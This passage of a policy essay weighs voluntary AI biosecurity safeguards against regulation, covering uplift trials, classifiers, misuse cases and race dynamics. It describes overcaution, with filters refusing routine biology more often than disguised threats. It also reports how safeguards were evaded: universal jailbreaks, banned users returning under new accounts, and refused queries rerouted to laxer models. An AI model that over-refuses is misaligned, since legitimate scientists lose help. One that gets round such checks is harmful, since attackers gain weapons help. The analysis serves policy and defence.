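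Anthropic had also become more confident about the danger. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave significant help, and in August 2026 it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. Anthropic was less consistent in its September system card, judging in the summary that the new model has CB-1 capabilities but writing later that it is difficult to be fully confident. The safeguards stayed on regardless and were still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered biomedical researchers access to the less restricted Mythos if they applied and passed checks.

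OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", the highest level in its framework for a model's ability to help with such attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level. This is weak evidence about biological safeguards, but it suggests that the company was by then in the habit of acting under uncertainty.

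Outside these three companies, the precautions are harder to compare. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a policy of refusing requests showing clear intent to cause serious harm, with extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. The other developers also use refusal policies, but adopting one does not amount to declaring that the model may be dangerous. Anthropic has said that some other companies, which it did not name, now use classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own.

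### The case for self-governance

Defenders of self-governance can point out that these companies took precautions that US law did not require, even though doing so cost money and annoyed customers. A purely selfish company might well not have done so, because it would have to pay for little of the harm from an attack. The precautions also turned out to be affordable. In February 2026, after nine months of experience, Anthropic (2026) concluded that ASL-3 had been feasible "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That is useful evidence against any developer's claim that it cannot afford similar measures.

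The companies also acted before anyone had proved that the models were dangerous. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A law that applied only after a regulator had demonstrated danger might never have covered any of these models.

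Speed is another advantage. Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had it ready for its next frontier model. In 2026 it rewrote and retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within about two months of the launch. The federal government was 15 months late with its DNA screening policy, and Congress has yet to pass a screening law. If the technology changes every few months, a safeguard that takes years to amend could be out of date for most of the time it is in force.

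Developers also know their models better than a regulator does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now favours binding rules, but he argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is hard to foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks from AI would take or how best to test for them, and that an early law could have created pointless work while missing the real dangers.

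Later events give this argument some support. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards mainly to stop people with basic training, but a year later it was also worried about well-funded experts. A statute requiring the narrow filters of 2025 would soon have needed amending. This makes it easier to defend the Trump administration's preference for working with developers on testing instead of giving them orders.

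Good practice also spread among developers. Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic argues that its policy encouraged the others, and that the ideas in such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. On this view, companies can try out safeguards and discard the bad ones before legislators make any of them compulsory.

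In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for NTI, biosecurity specialist Nikki Teran also praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its capabilities and limitations. She recommended several of the company's practices to other developers. Since NTI also wants compulsory DNA screening, its approval counts for more than praise from within the AI industry.

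### How far the evidence goes

All this makes it hard to argue that voluntary precautions are only for show. But that isn't enough for them to replace a law, which is needed mainly for companies that would rather not comply and for precautions that companies would rather not pay for.

The three companies that made declarations had already written policies on when to act. They were among the developers most likely to do so, and their behaviour is no evidence of what a less willing developer would do with an equally capable model. Teran's article ends on a similar concern, that the challenge is to make this level of care standard practice.

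Developers also seem to have given up little, though the descriptions are rather vague. Someone who thinks self-governance is robust would have predicted the 2025 declarations, but so would someone who thinks it lasts only while developers give up little, so the declarations do little to settle which view is right. Fable 5 is more informative, because Anthropic knowingly made its best public model nearly useless for a whole branch of science.

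Even so, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests partly to avoid delaying general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months while it made the safeguards more precise. The company said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could. That was a reasonable choice, and the broad block may well have been safer than waiting for a finer filter. But the burden of the precaution fell on biologists, whose requests were refused, while Anthropic did not have to postpone its launch.

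A company faces a harder choice when it has no adequate safeguard to add. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Google makes a similar promise. Helen King, who is responsible for this area at Google DeepMind, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate protections. She added that no model had reached that level. The three declarations did not test such promises, because each company believed it had adequate safeguards ready.

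Anthropic doubts that its experience with ASL-3 will carry over to more dangerous models. It warned in February 2026 that the costs might not stay reasonable, and that the strongest protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has described as "currently not possible". A company that cannot meet a standard alone might still meet it with government help, or if its competitors had to meet it too, but it cannot arrange either of these by being conscientious.

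It is also unclear how much the companies copied one another. Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the Seoul summit, so government pressure may explain its decision just as well as Anthropic's example does. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, other developers and governments would agree on the danger and act together. It reports that this mostly did not happen, because it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, which weakened its public case.

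The later evidence does not show purely voluntary behaviour either. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic assessed the model under the RSP and under a second framework, which it uses to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI. Both frameworks contain the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic might well have kept its safeguards without those laws, but nobody can now observe whether it would have. The 2025 declarations are clearer evidence of voluntary behaviour, although they cover only a few months and relatively cheap measures.

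The arguments from speed and uncertainty show that some laws would be worse than self-governance, but not all. Congress could require a developer to add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and leave the design of the filters to its engineers. This would preserve much of what worked in 2025 and extend it to companies that have no such policy. Someone would also have to judge whether the developer had really ruled the danger out. Companies now largely make that judgement themselves, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to have independent assessors examine its biological risks.

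### What the developers say about regulation

Anthropic, which has done most to develop these policies, has never offered them as an alternative to law. In November 2023, Amodei told governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). He did not want legislators to copy the RSP word for word, since it was a first attempt and surely flawed. He hoped that companies would improve on it and that governments would turn the best parts into rules for testing and auditing, with proper oversight. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* also presented the policy "crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

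A year later he was more specific. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said at a US government event in San Francisco, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), although he added that governments needed to be very careful about how they did it. In his later essay, he recalls that Anthropic had considered transparency laws the right approach for that period, which seems somewhat inconsistent with this remark. The company did concentrate on transparency in 2025, and supported the laws in California and New York.

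By June 2026 Dario Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His proposal would require the most powerful models to be tested by qualified outsiders for four dangers, including biological weapons. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

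Like the DNA suppliers that already screen, Anthropic would benefit from a law that made its competitors pay for safeguards too. Rich companies can also comply with complicated rules more easily than new ones can. Amodei's support therefore does not prove that his proposal is good. But people who cite Anthropic's conduct as proof that voluntary policies are enough still have to explain why Anthropic disagreed before it made its first declaration and has since asked for stricter rules.

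Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction, though less far. In July 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a frontier AI standards body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. His proposal resembles the pairing of INPO and the NRC in nuclear power. Whether it would work as well depends on whether the government could stop a release when the experts found a problem.

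## Whether the developer's tests and safeguards can be trusted

Neither developers nor a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could test a model by letting someone try to build a biological weapon with its help. Developers therefore have to infer from indirect evidence whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If they think it may have, they must also judge whether their safeguards would stop an attacker, without a real attacker to test them on.

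### How a developer decides that a model may be dangerous

The least expensive tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. They made up around 40% of Anthropic's published biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They are also the only tests that are easy to compare across companies and over time. But models soon become too capable for them. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. Such a score shows that the model knows a lot of virology, but not whether someone with no laboratory experience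 could use its answers.

Developers therefore also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that testers can adapt to what the model does, so they can explore risks that nobody thought to write a question about. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

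Such ratings capture what a benchmark misses. The experts noticed, for example, that the model's assessments of its own plans were too optimistic until someone challenged it, and that users who knew the subject caught its mistakes while others carried them forward. But the panels are tiny, and MCNAIR's review of the system card suggests that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts. The reviewers still agreed with the company's main finding that the model probably fell short of CB-2, a higher threshold for models that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new kinds of weapon.

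The best evidence is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with a control group who don't. Without the control group, it is hard to know how much the model contributed. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may have been right, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not test this.

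### What the controlled trials found

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of about ten people had up to two days to write a plan, some using only the internet and others also using a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for those written without a model. This large, 2.5-fold difference helps explain why Anthropic would not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. However, the test graded only written plans, and in similar work that Anthropic described earlier that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

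The effect can be even larger when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the models' full benefit.

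The largest trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a much less alarming result. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a safety course and a well-equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the biology. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

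Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on the measure the researchers chose in advance.

The trial's result is less reassuring than it looks because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that range, a model could somewhat reduce a novice's chances of success or more than double them.

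Other details suggest that the models helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the stage, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner would probably learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it than from reading instructions.

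The trial doesn't establish how much uplift should worry a legislator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' estimate that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial of the same kind found a fivefold uplift. By that estimate, the plausible range from the 2025 trial is well below the level that would double the risk. However, these are guesses about a very rare event, and the same project's forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to finish the core tasks.

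The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had been more worried two months before the trial came out. Transformer reported its conclusion under the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings can both be true, since a model can help novices get much further through a difficult procedure without helping many of them finish it.

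A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post, argues that experts will get dangerous help first and that trials should use realistic attackers. There is good reason to think so, because a trained biologist can tell when a model is wrong and knows what to ask next, which the novices in the laboratory could not do. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with PhD-level biologists, those who used a model scored 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, although graders did not judge even the best plans fully workable. The counterargument is that novices far outnumber virologists, so even a small uplift for novices could add many potential attackers. No published trial on the scale of the Boston-area one has measured how much a 2026 model helps a trained person at the bench, which is probably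 the most important gap in the evidence.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" because its models have become too capable for quick tests to show whether they pose a serious biological risk, and slower studies with human participants finish after stronger models have appeared.

The laboratory trial shows how quickly this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during its last three weeks, and the researchers made them available to participants. The last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos 5, that it thought could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. It described its decision on the higher threshold as much less clear than for earlier models.

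Six months from the last session to publication is fast compared with other fields. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial appeared 21 months after the release of the model it tested, while the median preprint appeared after three. Randomised trials are the most rigorous method but also the slowest, and funding more of them would not remove the delay.

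When test results are inconclusive, a developer's response therefore depends more on its policy than on its data. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards, and Epoch AI judged Anthropic largely justified in doing so. But a less cautious company with the same evidence could cite the 5.2% and 6.6% from the laboratory trial and truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift. For detection, the rule for handling inconclusive results matters more than the quality of the tests, and each company currently writes its own rule.

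### Comparing developers and checking their work

The companies' 2025 thresholds also differ on who gets the model's help and what that person is compared with. The choice of comparison can decide the result, because a model may look dangerous next to a web search but harmless next to last year's models. A developer that always used last year's models as its baseline could report a small uplift every time while the total uplift kept growing.

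*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that companies' biological tests are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much. Companies mostly test the ordinary public version of a model and pay less attention to other arrangements, such as special access for approved researchers. Outsiders also see little of how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings. These companies already have to assess biological risks under EU law, so a legal duty to test does not fix these problems unless it also specifies how to report the tests.

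Model reports are uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed ones from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the others left out. NTI has since set up a group to make such tests comparable. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) starts from the premise that a test of a bare model, a test of the finished product, a test of its safeguards and a trial with people support different conclusions. This distinction is missing from many public arguments.

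Better reporting would help outsiders follow a company's reasoning, but they would still depend on the company for the facts. Anthropic ran most of its September 2026 tests itself. It gave outside groups access to check some risks, such as how far the model could act on its own. MCNAIR found no sign that outsiders had similarly assessed chemical and biological risks before release, which it called "highly concerning". Anthropic's revised safety framework does require outside experts to review its periodic risk reports under certain conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic said its current models did not yet meet those conditions, though it was running trial reviews.

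Outside testers can protect their independence to some extent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, keeps the solutions to its private tests from developers, gives them only overall scores so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids them to train on the material. It also publishes independent reports where it thinks disclosure is appropriate. These rules are sensible, but they don't give SecureBio the power to test a model if its developer objects.

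The leading developers do fairly well at detection. They test before release, publish a good deal, and have acted on suspicion without waiting for proof. But outsiders can rarely confirm a finding that a model is safe, and a careless developer would want to publish such a finding.

### How the safeguards fit together

Once a company decides to treat a model as dangerous, it relies on several safeguards at once, such as refusals, classifiers, account reviews and vetted access. It can also filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts these measures by function but does not recommend a combination, because researchers are still working out how well each one resists attack.

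One filter isn't enough, because it would miss some dangerous conversations and most of those it flagged would be harmless. Suppose a filter catches 84% of dangerous conversations about biology, the share that OpenAI reported for its reasoning model on a hard set of examples. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 conversations about biology is dangerous and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 84 dangerous ones, miss 16, and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be dangerous. A company can't ban everyone the filter flags, so somebody has to review the whole account, including who the customer is, what else they have asked, and whether their requests together suggest a threat.

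A long weapons project gives a developer's filter many chances to catch the person behind it. Someone who has to get past the filter fifty times will probably fail at least once, even if the filter is mediocre, and one failure may be enough to bring in an investigator. But this holds only if the attempts are independent. A "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets round a model's safety rules, can be reused, so the filter's average catch rate doesn't predict how likely someone who has one is to be caught. The time skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak is therefore more informative than a developer's published catch rate.

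False alarms matter for safety as well as convenience, because if a filter blocks too much ordinary science, customers complain or leave, and the company comes under pressure to loosen it. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin around harmful ones. In August 2026 it reduced Fable 5's biology redirections, mainly by using a more precise classifier to narrow that margin. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement gave no catch rate, so outsiders know how much false alarms fell but can't tell whether protection suffered.

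Vetted access would ease the conflict by letting real biologists through. But safety would then depend more on the vetting and less on the filter, since approved users face much weaker restrictions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, therefore recommends that companies assess the safeguards on each version of a model they offer, rather than once per model. It also notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between companies, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

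### How well the safeguards hold up

The most useful outside evidence comes from AISI, because it has tested many companies' systems over several years. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time its testers needed to find them had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Protection varied widely between companies. Transformer reported that AISI said the difference usually depended on how much effort and money a company had put into its defences.

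Several hours of work by professionals is a serious obstacle for an untrained person acting alone, the attacker that the 2025 safeguards mainly targeted, but a government or a well-funded group could easily arrange it. If effort explains most of the variation between companies, the weaker ones could do better with methods that already exist, which is an argument for requiring them to.

AISI has also run biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. It found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and says it helped fix critical ones. The voluntary system is at its best when a skilled government tester works with companies that want to know what is wrong, as here, but the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

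Testers with less privileged access report worse results. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tried 16 combinations of models and supporting software on routine research tasks and on tasks that concealed a threat. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that leading models missed many of the concealed threats and also refused a significant share of the routine work. When the providers' automatic blocks left the decision to the model, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused only 13% to 20% of the threatening tasks, although LatchBio warns that these estimates are preliminary and rest on few cases. LatchBio's follow-up, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, adds that the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine questions more often than risky ones.

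LatchBio sells to the scientists whom these refusals annoy, so it has an interest in arguing that safeguards block routine work. Its disguised tasks may also be harder to recognise than most real misuse. But a filter that stops honest scientists more often than disguised threats is probably reacting more to alarming words than to danger. Similarly, 89.6% of the novices in Zhang's trial reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The companies may never have meant to block much of that information, since they concentrate on a narrow range of weapons-related help.

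Safeguards can also fail because someone inside the company switches them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use disabled the biological filters for outside contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model. The same setting turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Many of these were presumably legitimate tests, but Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

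Red-teaming the public product would not have found that gap, because that product had its filters on. An inspector with access to the company's systems might have found it. The public knows about the failure because Anthropic looked for it and reported it.

### The misuse cases of September 2026

Tests show how safeguards perform when friendly testers attack them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, has some evidence from real use. It describes many cases of hacking, fraud and surveillance, along with five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

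| Research | What the filters did | What Claude supplied | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research papers | Banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the platform returned within days |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Planning, data analysis and editing on older models, over several weeks | Discovered the work in May 2026, after thousands of messages, and banned the user |
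| Immune evasion in the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour | Banned the account, on a date it did not give |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Let most of it through | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for improving them | Banned the account in May 2026 |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Let most of it through | Design work and progress reports | Banned two accounts in May 2026 |

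The filters worked well against what Anthropic had built them to stop. In the chikungunya case, a blocked request led investigators to a platform that was supplying Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In the bird flu case, the researcher could use only weak models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The venom and toxin projects fell outside the filters' purpose, which was to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic now thinks no filter is enough on its own in such areas, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological help is through programmes for verified users.

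The bans look much weaker. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and was developing the service from new accounts within weeks. The platform's developers also changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude continued to help edit the chikungunya research. The bird flu researcher had exchanged thousands of messages before Anthropic noticed. The grant application took an hour, so even very quick detection would have come too late.

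Anthropic investigated but could not say whether any of these people meant harm, because the same experiment can prepare a vaccine or a weapon, and a grant application will describe the benign purpose in either case. The scientists may not know the purpose themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. "We do not assert that they intended harm," the company wrote. ABC News included this caveat in *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026), although the headline gives a stronger impression.

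This uncertainty affected the grounds for the bans. For the venom and toxin projects, Anthropic cited its rule against customers in unsupported regions, not its rules on biology. The regional rule was easier to apply, because a company can establish a customer's location more easily than their intent. A researcher doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, and it is unclear what Anthropic would have done.

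Someone who trusts self-governance can read these cases as a success. The company's filters stopped the most worrying requests or sent them to weaker models. Its investigators found activity that governments might not have seen, and it shared what it learned about the chikungunya platform with authorities and other AI companies. It then published an account that included its own failures, although, as far as the company indicated, no law required this. Anthropic did not think the cases showed an imminent threat made worse by Claude.

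A sceptic could still object that the public learned only what Anthropic chose to disclose, months after the bans. Outsiders cannot check whether these five cases are typical or the ones Anthropic was most willing to discuss. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, and Anthropic did not say how many. The timing is another reason for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and WDBO, a US radio station, pointed out that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation over safety two days before the report came out. The share sale is the better reason for caution, because a report that long must have been under way well before he resigned.

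The sceptic's reading carries more weight in the choice between voluntary precautions and rules. Good evidence shows that Anthropic's filters work within their intended range, and it would be unfair to hold the company's openness against it. But Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. Other developers' models attract scientists too, including the users Claude turned away. Those developers may have seen nothing comparable, may not have looked, or may have kept what they found to themselves, and a legislator currently has no way to tell which.

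## Whether precautions survive competition

Even a developer with good tests and filters has to keep paying for them while rivals compete for its customers. Some precautions are easier to keep than others. Most users never notice a filter that blocks a narrow set of weapons questions, so keeping it loses the developer few customers. Delaying a finished model until the filter works is much harder, because customers can get a newer model from a rival.

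### Why two careful companies may both cut corners

The earlier sum about a $200 million safeguard considered one developer by itself. Now suppose there are two, A and B, and each would make $2 billion a year if they split the market evenly and nothing went wrong. The other figures are invented too:

- The safeguard costs each developer that adopts it $200 million a year.
- If only one adopts it, $400 million of yearly business moves to the other, whose model comes out sooner or refuses less.
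- Each developer without the safeguard costs both of them $300 million a year in expected losses, because an attack using either model would bring lost customers and harsh new laws for the whole industry.

| Yearly result, $ billion | B adopts the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | A 1.8, B 1.8 | A 1.1, B 2.1 |
| A skips it | A 2.1, B 1.1 | A 1.4, B 1.4 |

If company B adopts the safeguard, company A makes $2.1 billion by skipping it and $1.8 billion by adopting it. If B skips it, A makes $1.4 billion by skipping it too and $1.1 billion by adopting it. A is therefore $300 million better off without the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both skip it, even if neither is reckless, and each makes $1.4 billion instead of the $1.8 billion it would have made if both had adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

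A rule that binds both companies changes the choice if the expected penalty for skipping the precautions is more than $300 million a year. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $600 million. The $750,000 maximum fine in the Senate's DNA screening bill is too small to change the decision.

The problem could also go away without a rule. By the same arithmetic, if the careful developer lost less than $100 million of business instead of $400 million, skipping the safeguard would no longer pay. So customers don't have to reward safety, as long as they don't punish it much. Recruits and investors who prefer a careful company can make up for some lost customers. Lawsuits would work if they cost the careless developer an extra $300 million a year on average, though victims of an outbreak would struggle to trace it to a model. The companies also compete again with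 every new model, so each could keep its safeguard for as long as the other did. But each would have to see what the other was doing, and outsiders can't easily tell how long a company tested a model or how well it guards the weights.

The example favors the developers by assuming that A's safeguard still prevents $300 million of harm even after B has skipped the safeguard. An attacker can use B's model instead, so the real figure may be much lower. The companies may not share an interest in a rule either. If each careless developer cost them only $50 million, the safeguard's value to the company in the earlier calculation, both would make more with no safeguard, and only the public would gain from a rule.

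In the table, a large enough disaster would make every developer careful, once the expected loss from each careless developer passed $600 million. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to human-level AI in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe, and the rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe is. In an older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers also pay more and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. A biological attack is closer to the shared case, since most of the victims would have no connection to the careless developer and careful developers would also suffer from the backlash.

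### The number of rivals and what they know

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

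When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of *n* teams settles on the safety level

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by making its own victory more dangerous.

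The danger also rises when teams know each other's abilities, which surprised the three researchers. With the same settings, the formulas then give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. The leader can see how far ahead it is, and at full enmity it takes exactly as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none if it is barely ahead. Adding teams can lower the danger, however, if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

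The leading AI developers know they are close together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei estimates that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under this model of competition, being that close is a bad position to be in.

The model reduces competition to one race with one winner and no customers, and its only disaster is an accident with the winner's AI. Biological misuse is worse in one way, since an attacker can also use a losing company's AI. The danger in the model comes from companies knowing about their rivals' abilities, so the result doesn't justify secrecy in general. The two companies in the table would need to know about each other's safeguards to trust each other, so a law that made developers publish their safety practices would probably help.

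### Competing on safety

Amodei answers that companies can compete to be the safest, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

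This is plausible, and it would change the numbers in the table. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so losing them could hurt a company more than adopting a safeguard would. This may be one reason safety frameworks spread in 2023 and 2024.

Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top always wins. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that his strategy works best for a leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to run both races, and that it sets the standard for the top far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly because they want to be hired, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value.

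Competition for reputation also does little to protect precautions that outsiders can't see, such as an extra month of testing.

### Evidence of pressure to release

Testing time seems to have shrunk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its leading models, rather than the months they once had. One person who had tested the 2023 model GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true of benchmarks, but automation can't speed up a team of experts probing a model for unexpected abilities in the same way.

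Companies have also released products before the documents that explain their risks. OpenAI opened Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from online sources, to its highest-paying subscribers on February 2, 2025. It published the system card on February 25, warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, about three weeks before its model card. The delays don't prove that either company skipped the tests, but people were using both products for weeks before outsiders could check.

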